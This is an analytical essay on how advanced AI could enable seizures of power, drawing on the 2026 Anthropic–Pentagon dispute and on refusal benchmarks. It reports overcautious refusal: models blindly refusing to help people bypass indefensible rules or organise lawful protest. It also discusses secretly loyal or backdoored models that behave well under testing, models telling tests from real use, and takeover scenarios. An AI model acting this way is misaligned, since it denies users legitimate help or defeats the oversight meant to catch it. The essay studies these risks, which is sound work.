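| Law on supply chain risk | Older and narrower, from 2010 | Broader, from 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person manipulates a product so that it fails to work |
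| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin had suspended the government's measures in March. In her final ruling she also struck down the boycott by contractors and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She noted that the government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could reach into installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left "trust" as the government's only reason. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

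The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that intentions were irrelevant. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government disliked. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

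Henderson's objection matters beyond this contract because a supplier that wants to prevent misuse has less reason to refuse openly if open refusal and covert sabotage bring the same penalty. It might instead agree to everything and secretly train its model to hold back, which would look much like the hidden loyalty the Pentagon says it fears.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the exclusion under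 the 2018 law stands until a court rules otherwise.

### What the other suppliers did

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, but the Pentagon still found a replacement.

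Competition keeps customers from depending on one powerful supplier, but it also makes it harder for a company to block a government by refusing on principle. Any helper the plotters can't replace can stop them by refusing, whereas interchangeable suppliers can stop them only if they all refuse. If five companies could each do a job, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing an illegitimate request, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 33 percent (0.8^5). Punishing the first company to refuse would lower that chance, because the other four would have seen what happened to it. The government could also run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and then it would not need any supplier's consent.

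Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public, brought the dispute before two courts and led agencies to explain themselves in writing. In Berlin, the Reichsbank's refusal delayed Kapp until other people could act. A refusal by Anthropic could serve the same purpose in an emergency, if others acted before a competitor filled the order.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic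 shut the models down worldwide because it could not check its users' nationalities at scale. The export controls covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The government cited national security but did not publish the order. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said government researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", the Free Press Journal reported.

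The legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. A rule that would have put model weights on the control list might have strengthened the legal basis, but the administration had rescinded it in May 2025. In Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal standard for using it.

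Anthropic obeyed the order, so no court tested it in those 18 days. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion at the time. Its quick compliance is the best evidence from 2026 that even a very rich AI company obeys the state.

Anthropic could lawfully refuse to sign a contract with the Pentagon in February, but defying the June demand would have meant violating export controls, which is a crime. It is also easier for a government to stop a product than to obtain one. The Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to keep working on new versions of Claude to get an unrestricted one against the company's will. The Commerce Department only had to make Anthropic more afraid of prosecution than of losing sales to stop Fable 5.

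OpenAI resisted less. On 26 June it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. It added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

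A government that can stop a dangerous model in an afternoon has a strong defence against a company that attempts a takeover, but the same power would help a president who attempted one. A 30-day review period gives the executive access to each new model before Congress, the courts, the press or the opposition can use it, and a list of vetted customers lets the executive choose who gets access next. The administration's worries about cyberattacks were reasonable, and there is no evidence that it intended to give a few officials exclusive access, but procedures adopted for security can have that effect.

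The June order also targeted customers. Anthropic described it as covering only foreign nationals, so the company's American staff could presumably keep using both models internally. The order was meant to reduce danger, but for 18 days it left fewer people with access to the strongest Claude models.

### Could a leading company overpower the state?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the balance of power between companies and states could reverse if AI progresses fast enough. She notes that defending against AI increasingly requires AI. Developers already need models to find software flaws before attackers do, and auditors and police may soon need them too. Everyone would then depend on the companies with the best models.

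This would be tolerable if several companies had equally good models, as they do now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that once AI does most of the work of AI research, better models would speed up the development of still better ones, and a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability. The leader might then have a system that neither ordinary institutions nor its rivals' AI could defend against.

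She describes two ways a company could use such a lead, both of which depend on exclusive access. It could sell the police and the armed forces AI trained to serve the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop advanced weapons. Automated research would also make the lead easier to hide, because fewer researchers would know about it and the company could sell weaker models than it used itself.

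Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that the first four months after full automation bring three years' progress, which is nine times the recent rate. To work out how large the lead might become, suppose that the leader automates its research four months before a rival, and that each company speeds up ninefold for four months and then returns to the old pace. The table measures progress in months at the recent rate.

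| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

A four-month lead would briefly grow to three years, roughly the gap between a company with the models of December 2026 and opponents with only those of December 2023. If the rival were one month behind instead of four, the gap would peak at nine months. Under these assumptions, the advantage would then disappear as quickly as it came, so the leader would have to use it within a few months. If the fast progress continued, the gap would last much longer.

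Davidson's figure also leaves a 60 percent chance of slower progress than this. Experiments need chips, and a company cannot multiply its chips as fast as it can copy its AI researchers. With no acceleration, the gap in the table would stay at four months.

### How much a few months are worth

Recent cyber tests suggest that a few months can sometimes matter a great deal, even at the ordinary pace of progress. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series OpenAI announced in June, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

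If someone had kept the Astra models private that autumn while everyone else had only GPT-5.6, they could have broken into systems that other people's AI could neither attack nor adequately test. The result is limited as evidence about a real conflict because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real defenders would also have their own AI.

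Breaking into networks would also not be enough to govern a country. Steckler's objection to takeovers by rogue AI applies here too, because most American weapons are not connected to the internet and people guard them. A company that wanted its own weapons would need factories, materials and test sites, which take a long time to assemble and are hard to hide. Four months is very little time to do this, even with excellent designs.

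### What the state still holds

A company that tried to overpower the government would need the cooperation of many people outside its research staff, even if AI did all of its research. Most AI developers buy their chips from Nvidia and rent much of their computing from a few cloud providers, and their data centres need electricity from the grid. The government can order chip makers, cloud providers and utilities to stop serving a company, and it can freeze the company's accounts or arrest its executives.

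Rivals are a further obstacle to a company using its AI against the state, because the government could turn to competitors whose models were a few months behind. The best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, are also only some months behind the leaders. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of such models once they publish the weights, so no company could withdraw them from a government that needed them. At today's pace of progress, these alternatives would be nearly as good as the leader's models, but in the fourth month of the table they would be three years out of date.

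The state's advantages help only if officials notice the danger in time and can act without the company. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which is longer than the whole period of rapid progress in the table. It could have moved faster in an emergency, since the personnel office blocked Claude within hours. But Cotra imagines a country that has to rely on Claude to protect itself from Claude. Officials would face a hard choice if they had to cut off a supplier while its AI was defending their networks.

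Selling the government a disloyal AI would avoid many of these obstacles, because the state would supply the weapons and the access. Michael warned in his memo that a model from a hostile company could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", though Lin found no evidence of any in Claude. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models, but this is only partly reassuring, since the same uncertainty applies to every supplier, including the replacements. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version on realistic prompts before they use it. These tests find ordinary faults, but a secretly loyal model would behave well during them and act on its loyalty only when it mattered.

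The evidence from 2026 suggests that no AI company could overpower the American government. In June, Anthropic could not keep its products on sale for even an afternoon against the government's wishes. That does not prove the government would also win in the later period Cotra's argument concerns, after a fast feedback loop has begun. The outcome then would depend heavily on whether the government knew what the company had.

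### Audits and disclosure

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is the main new arrangement for outside checks. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

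Auditors could help a great deal with the problem of exclusive access, because somebody outside the company would know how strong its internal models were, how much of its research AI was doing, and who could change what the models learned. But the commitments are voluntary, the companies hire the auditors, and the deadline for hiring them comes before the deadline for the standards. An AI auditor who sees only the finished model, without the training data or the instructions that shaped it, also has nothing like the bank records that a financial auditor can compare with a company's books.

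An accord with the White House also offers little protection against a takeover by the president. If auditors reported only to the executive, a president planning a takeover would learn which company had the most useful models, and the audits would tell Congress nothing.

Cotra proposes two stronger rules and says a third party would have to verify both. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. This targets exclusive access, because a company could no longer keep a much better AI than its customers had. But criminals and foreign governments could also buy a model able to take over a hardened network for $168, which is why the June controls pushed in the opposite direction. It would be safer to make companies withhold dangerous models from their own researchers until the public could have them, but companies need to study a model before they can make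 it safe to sell.

Disclosure without sale is a possible compromise. A company would have to report what its internal models can do and give supervised access to a limited number of outsiders who could use them for defence. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos and shared the model for defensive security work before any general release. How well the scheme prevents a takeover depends on who gets access. If only the executive and a few large companies do, it merely enlarges the small group with exclusive access.

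Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to adopt internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. For example, a company could require several people to approve every change to a model's training, much as two officers must act together to launch a missile. This would work best while humans still did much of the research. If AI systems did both the training and the checking, and all of them answered to the same executive, requiring several approvals would add little protection.

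### Access for Congress and the courts

Legislatures and courts need capable AI for the same reason police do. A congressional committee checking whether an automated agency obeys the law may have to search millions of decisions, and a judge may have to rule on a model's behaviour within hours.

In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive-branch agency that buys goods and services for the federal government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. On the evening of the ban, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If Congress and the courts got their AI only through an executive-branch agency, a president could cut it off with a social media post. They could instead have their own contracts with more than one supplier and some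 computers of their own, which would cost little compared with the federal budget.

Better AI tools would not have made the courts much faster in 2026. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took over five months. A month later, an appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on the parallel designation. It had already refused to suspend that designation in April, giving more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to a single company's financial losses. Judges who defer to the executive in wartime could still do so even if they had excellent AI.

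### One national project?

Some people think the government should merge advanced AI development into a single national project. Supporters argue, and Cotra agrees, that private companies should not have the power of nation states. Supporters also say a single project would end the race between companies that cuts into time for safety work. It would be easier to guard against spies, and inspectors would have only one place to watch. Congress could set its rules by law, as it does for nuclear weapons, instead of relying on voluntary promises.

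Cotra points out that keeping several companies level would tighten the race, leaving them less room to make their systems safe, and that a government could hardly fine-tune the gap between them.

The argument against a national project is that it would deliberately create exclusive access, and whoever controlled the executive would control the project. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse a contract term, sue and publish its reasons because it was a separate company with other customers. The head of a national laboratory who refused the same demand could be fired that day. The dispute also weakens the assumption that public control would bring stricter limits, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did. Secrecy would increase the danger, since the people best able to recognise an abuse could go to prison for disclosing it.

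For a rough calculation, suppose that whoever heads an advanced AI project has a 2 percent chance of attempting a takeover. Suppose also that an attempt would succeed 50 percent of the time if the project had exclusive access, and 10 percent of the time if it had strong rivals.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
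| Three projects with similar AI | 5.9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Three projects, but the leader pulls far ahead | 5.9% at most | 50% | Between 1.0% and 2.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. With three projects, three people might be tempted to seize power, so three projects are safer than one only if rivalry cuts an attempt's chance of success by about two-thirds or more. It probably does while the companies are months apart and progress is steady. If research accelerates ninefold, the rivals may be too far behind to restrain the leader during the critical months. The last row gives a range because several companies may be able to act, or only one. The risk is the same as with one project if only the leader can act, and higher if several companies expect to win and try.

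The 2 percent could also differ between the arrangements. A national project might be much harder to misuse than a private company with one dominant founder if Congress appointed its board, its inspectors reported to both parties and every major change required the consent of several people. A project that answered only to the president would be easier to misuse than either.

A government could leave development with several companies and centralise only the functions that benefit from it, such as protecting model weights from theft and testing internal models. This would be a middle course between full competition and a merger. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the body doing the testing should not also be the customer asking for fewer limits.

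## Tests of whether AI models refuse to help seize power

When a government runs an AI model on its own computers, the supplier can no longer block particular uses, but the model may still refuse them because developers train models to decline some requests. In 2026 several research groups tested whether models refuse to help seize power.

If AI models refuse to help seize power, they might replace some of the human refusals that automation removes. A model in Colonel Kim's post in Seoul would have had to notice that nobody had explained the flight, and refuse every later request too, including one from its owner. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so they could be a stronger check than soldiers if their refusal stopped a whole ministry's work at once. The same uniformity means that if the model complied, there would be nobody left to hesitate.

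### The rules models are supposed to follow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their models should behave. According to the summary in *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's should not erode civic participation.

Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic published in January 2026, includes a rule against helping anyone seize power, even at Anthropic's request. The reasoning is similar to the idea of necessary cooperation, because Anthropic wants Claude to refuse where soldiers, officials and employees might have refused.

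A rule against illegitimate power requires a judgement about what is legitimate, and a private company has trained that judgement into its product. *Law-following AI* is a proposal to rely on public law instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that agents able to do computer work as well as human experts could also commit crimes as well as experts, and calls on developers to design agents that obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review, explains that agents would rank legal compliance above their other goals, and would have legal duties without becoming legal persons with rights of their own. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them official power, and that agents must obey it even when someone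 instructs them to break it.

In effect, this would give software a version of the soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. It should work well against an order that is plainly criminal. In a takeover, though, the authorities often disagree about what the law requires. Suppose that an AI agent had controlled Seoul's airspace, and that the special forces had asked for more helicopters at two in the morning. The Assembly had already voted to end martial law, and the constitution obliged President Yoon to comply, but he had not yet done so. The agent would need a default rule for such a period, and each obvious candidate has a drawback:

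| Default rule | That night in Seoul | When opponents dispute a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the head of government until a court rules | The helicopters fly, and the Constitutional Court rules four months later | The government keeps working |
| Stop until the authorities agree | The helicopters stay on the ground | Anyone with a plausible legal argument can halt the government |
| Ask a designated official | The result depends on who appointed the official | The government waits for an answer |

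An AI agent could follow different defaults for different actions. Pension payments should continue during a constitutional dispute, for example, but the arrest of a legislator can wait. Somebody would have to set these defaults in advance, though, and courts may be slow to settle the dispute or may disagree with one another. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's supply chain designation within a month.

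Law-following AI would also do little against backsliding, because an elected government can change the law before it acts. A rule about legitimacy could in principle cover that case, but then the company that trained the model would be judging the legitimacy of an elected parliament's actions. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article a first step that leaves many important questions open. A follow-up report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), describes the technology as "plausibly desirable", which seems about right.

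### PowerBench

PowerBench, released in October 2026, measures how often models help with requests that would shift power between the user and someone else. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace a superior, or a licence that a competitor holds. Martorell and colleagues had language models write 576 of these requests, set in government, markets, the media and five other contexts. They added 192 control requests that don't shift power but that a cautious model might still decline, such as requests for dark fiction or an explanation of how a type of scam works.

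Twenty-four models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, each received all 768 requests once. Another AI model graded the answers. It counted an answer as a refusal only if nothing in it advanced the user's goal, so partial help after a warning counted as help. On a sample of 60 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of human reviewers 88 percent of the time.

| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
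|---|---|
| Self-empowerment: the user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment: someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing: the user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Power grabbing, from an individual | 13.8% |
| Power grabbing, from a society | 41.3% |
| Control: nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often. A power grab combines the other two types, since the user gains what someone else loses, yet models refused it 6 percentage points more often than the sum of the other two rates (23.6 − 3.1 − 14.5). Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models oppose the entrenchment of power.

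Models refused power grabs only slightly more often than control requests that had nothing to do with power, and models that often refused one kind tended to often refuse the other, so much of a model's score reflects how cautious it is in general. There is better evidence that models respond to power itself in the effect of scale. The refusal rate for power grabs tripled as the losing side grew from one person to a society, while the rate for control requests showed no such trend.

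Even so, the models helped with almost 59 percent of requests to take power from a society. Some of that help may have been appropriate, since Martorell and colleagues left illegal and harmful methods out of the requests. Taking power can also be legitimate. A useful assistant should help an opposition party write its manifesto, even though the party is trying to take power from a government.

The averages also overstate how well refusals would protect a society, because a plotter can choose which model to use and needs only one that complies. Average refusal of power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 percent for the most permissive model to 35.1 percent for the strictest. If five models each independently refused 41.3 percent of power grabs against a society, all five would refuse the same request only 1.2 percent of the time (0.413^5). Real models probably refuse many of the same requests,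 so the true figure would be higher.

Martorell and colleagues also varied the nationalities of the user and of whoever would lose power. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, but they favoured American users when nobody would lose power. They also resisted helping China take power from its allies and from neutral countries. American and Chinese models had the same biases. These biases could matter for diplomacy or trade, where models may answer millions of such requests, but they matter much less for a takeover, because those who gain power and those who lose it usually live in the same country.

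The result for AI users may matter more. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request when the message was presented as coming from an AI agent instead of a person. In the automated chain of command that Torges describes, machines would receive most of their orders from other machines, so such refusals could slow both illegal and legal orders on their way down. Martorell and colleagues point out that this difference also gives an AI agent an incentive to pose as a human.

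PowerBench has three major limitations. Each test was a single message, so it measured a model's first answer, not what a persistent user could eventually get. The requests didn't say what means would be used, so the results don't show how models would respond if someone asked for help arresting judges, which they might well refuse more often. Finally, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on lowered refusals on average. The refusal rate in a real attempt could therefore be higher or lower than the one measured.

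### The Dictatorship Eval

The other main test uses requests that are much more obviously authoritarian. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall, a political scientist, drew up 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments and ran them on five models in March 2026. The requests include a system that identifies protest organisers by facial recognition and a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts. Some scenarios involve companies, such as a request to hide a model's safety problems from inspectors. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

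Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

By July the public leaderboard covered 20 models, tested on 103 scenarios that Hall had kept back. These are the overall scores as copied on 20 July by Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
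|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 83.5% | Claude Fable 5: 91.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 0% | Muse Spark 1.1: 91.3% |
| Moonshot AI | | Kimi K3: 90.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 37.9% | Grok 4.5: 66.0% |
| Google | | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 53.4% |
| Zhipu AI | | GLM 5.2: 46.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus: 38.8% | Qwen 3.7 Plus: 45.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 1.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 11.7% |

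The blogger also claims that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request, which is inconsistent with its score of zero, so at least that score is doubtful. If the other scores are right, every developer with two models in the table improved, and xAI improved a great deal within one generation. Country of origin doesn't predict the scores well, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both Chinese but almost 80 points apart. The scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

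Developers have begun to use the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which is based on Hall's idea. An AI investigator poses as users who want help with coups, self-coups, election tampering or politically motivated surveillance, and another model scores how willingly Claude cooperates. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using his test in training as well as evaluation and that Opus 4.8 had improved on it. Training on such scenarios should make a model refuse more of them, but a high score is less informative if the training included the test questions, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

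Anthropic reports very low rates of cooperation with misuse overall, but Opus 4.8 occasionally complied with extreme requests, including some for help with autonomous weapons. The model could also easily tell Anthropic's invented scenarios from real sessions when asked. Tests of AI models may therefore reveal little about how they would behave in a real case, just as an army would learn little about whether soldiers would fire on a crowd if the soldiers knew they were in an exercise.

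In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used 96 requests adapted from Hall's. They paired 58 of these with other harmful requests of similar severity, to test whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to help with political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on the political requests. This difference disappeared when they left out two of the four American models, so the comparison is inconclusive. Both Hall and Liu's team found that refusals depended on how requests were worded.

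Hall is not sure how much models should refuse. If they never refuse, anyone who controls them can use them for repression. But a request to score "citizen engagement" could come from an ordinary city council or a police state, and the model often cannot tell which. A model that refused everything that might be repressive would be useless for most government work, and private companies would be overruling elected officials. Hall thinks both arguments are partly right. He would first make models better at recognising what they are helping to build, and let laws and contracts determine how they respond. That order makes sense because rules against helping with a coup have no effect if the model cannot recognise one.

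### When refusal protects a usurper

On the night of Yoon's self-coup, opposition lawmakers had to climb the Assembly's walls because the police had closed the gates. An AI model that told one of them how to get inside would have been helping to break a military order. A model that treated every rule as binding would have refused, and that refusal would have helped Yoon.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested AI models for what they call *blind refusal*, which is declining to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. Some of their 1,290 cases involve fair rules, as a control, but most involve a rule that is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, subject to a justified exception or imposed by an authority with no right to do so. In one case, a journalist needs help to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The researchers used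 AI judges to remove cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the model would have had another good reason to refuse.

The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around indefensible rules. In 57.5 percent of cases they discussed why the rule did not deserve obedience, yet they declined to help. Most of the cases concern rules made by bodies such as landlords, employers and schools, and only 24 involve a national government acting without legitimate authority, so the overall rate may not apply to a real usurper's rules. It does suggest that developers have trained models much more thoroughly to avoid rule-breaking than to consider who made the rule.

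The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary political speech. Testers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about countries with permissive governments and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive ones, where people presumably need the help more.

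In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Models from Chinese developers refused 86.1 percent of the requests when the activity was in China, 24.0 percent when it was in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent when it was in an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for a Chinese city and pointed the user to official channels.

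The Chinese models also refused 59.7 percent of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This is what one would expect if developers had adopted the priorities of Chinese censors, who worry more about organised groups than about criticism, but the experiment cannot show the cause. American models shared the tendency to a lesser degree. They refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

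A usurper could benefit from how AI models already behave, without changing any of them. In Singh's account, a coup's success depends on whether people expect others to resist, and the first hours matter most. If the new rulers banned demonstrations on the first morning, an assistant that declined to help with illegal gatherings would help enforce the ban.

Law-following AI faces this problem too, because plotters who control a state can issue decrees that look like law. An agent would have to tell such a decree from a valid statute. Human lawyers managed this in Seoul, but it can take them months. A narrower rule may be safer. A model could refuse to take part in using force or state power against elected bodies, courts or peaceful opponents, and be much more willing to help citizens meet, publish or vote. It would still sometimes help the wrong side, because people planning a coup also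 describe themselves as peaceful opponents of a tyrant.

### Refusals that an owner can remove

All these tests examine how a model answers ordinary users, who are not the people best placed to attempt a takeover. Hall makes this objection to his own test. He writes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's limits, and that testing the public version by talking to it would not reveal this.

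The easiest change requires no training, because a business or agency that deploys a model can usually give it standing instructions that apply to every conversation. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in AI models, found that a simple instruction of this kind made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. Promoting a view is different from helping with a coup, so this does not show that the models would have carried out illegal orders. But whoever deploys a model clearly has influence over it that its users do not.

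Anyone who can retrain a model can reduce its refusals even further, because refusal is a result of training. Developers also make versions without safeguards for their own use. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Claude Opus 4.7 to test Opus 4.8, since a model that refuses nothing is good at playing a malicious user. That is a legitimate use, but a score of 91 percent describes only one version of a model, and an executive who wanted help with a takeover would look for a version that refuses less.

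Companies can restrict who may use such versions and who may change a model's training, and some staff would probably object to an improper request. But these safeguards depend on people refusing, and a chief executive who no longer needed engineers to retrain a model could create a version loyal only to the chief executive while leaving the public version and its high test scores unchanged.

Open weights spread the same ability much more widely, because anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can train it further, including a government, an army or a wealthy faction. Some protections would be lost just by moving the model to another computer. Anthropic relies partly on safeguards outside the model to catch the extreme requests that Claude itself does not refuse. Liu and colleagues point out that such controls apply only to the provider's own service, whereas a restriction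 in the weights stays in every copy until someone trains it away.

The tests therefore measure a safeguard that restricts the public more than the powerful. A sergeant using a commercial chatbot would run into refusals that a defence ministry with its own retrained model would not. Refusals would still make a coup harder for people with few resources, like the soldiers who overthrew the governments of Ghana and Dahomey. They also matter inside a government, where most officials cannot retrain a model and would have to take an improper request to someone who can. That gives at least one more person a chance to object, unless the request comes from the model's owner.

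Chat tests are no better at ruling out secret loyalty, which would require evidence about who trained the model and how.

People who refuse an order often also alert others to it, as a deputy intelligence chief in Seoul did by making the arrest orders public. When a model refuses, usually only whoever made the request finds out, unless the company that runs the service is monitoring it, and they can then try another model.

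A model could in principle alert someone. Anthropic tests whether Claude leaks information on its own initiative to expose wrongdoing, but it lists this as a concerning behaviour. It also advises customers not to give its models powerful tools in settings where they might come across apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. This caution is understandable, because a model may misread what it sees, and few organisations would install software that might report them to the press by mistake. But a government that replaced its officials with such models would also remove the people who might have blown the whistle.

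It would be safer for the model to refuse and to record the request where its operator could not delete it and a court or legislative committee could read it. People outside the chain of command would then learn that something was wrong. Inspectors would also have to test the copy that an army or ministry was actually using, and retest it after every change. Both measures depend on the owner giving outsiders access, so a legislature would have to require them before it paid for the system.

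## Forethought's 2026 estimates of the likeliest routes

Heads of government and leaders of AI companies are best placed to remove a model's refusals. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November. It sets out the main routes by which such people could end up in control of everyone else's future and puts their combined probability at about 23 percent.

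### What the 23 percent means

The figure is the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if *superintelligence* arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and solving the alignment problem means making AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

This outcome is much larger than most takeovers. Yoon's self-coup would not have counted even if it had succeeded, because he would have controlled only South Korea. A world divided among thirty rival dictators would not count either, although nearly everyone in it would have lost power. But an outcome can count even if nobody breaks a law, so the estimate includes outcomes that no coup dataset would record.

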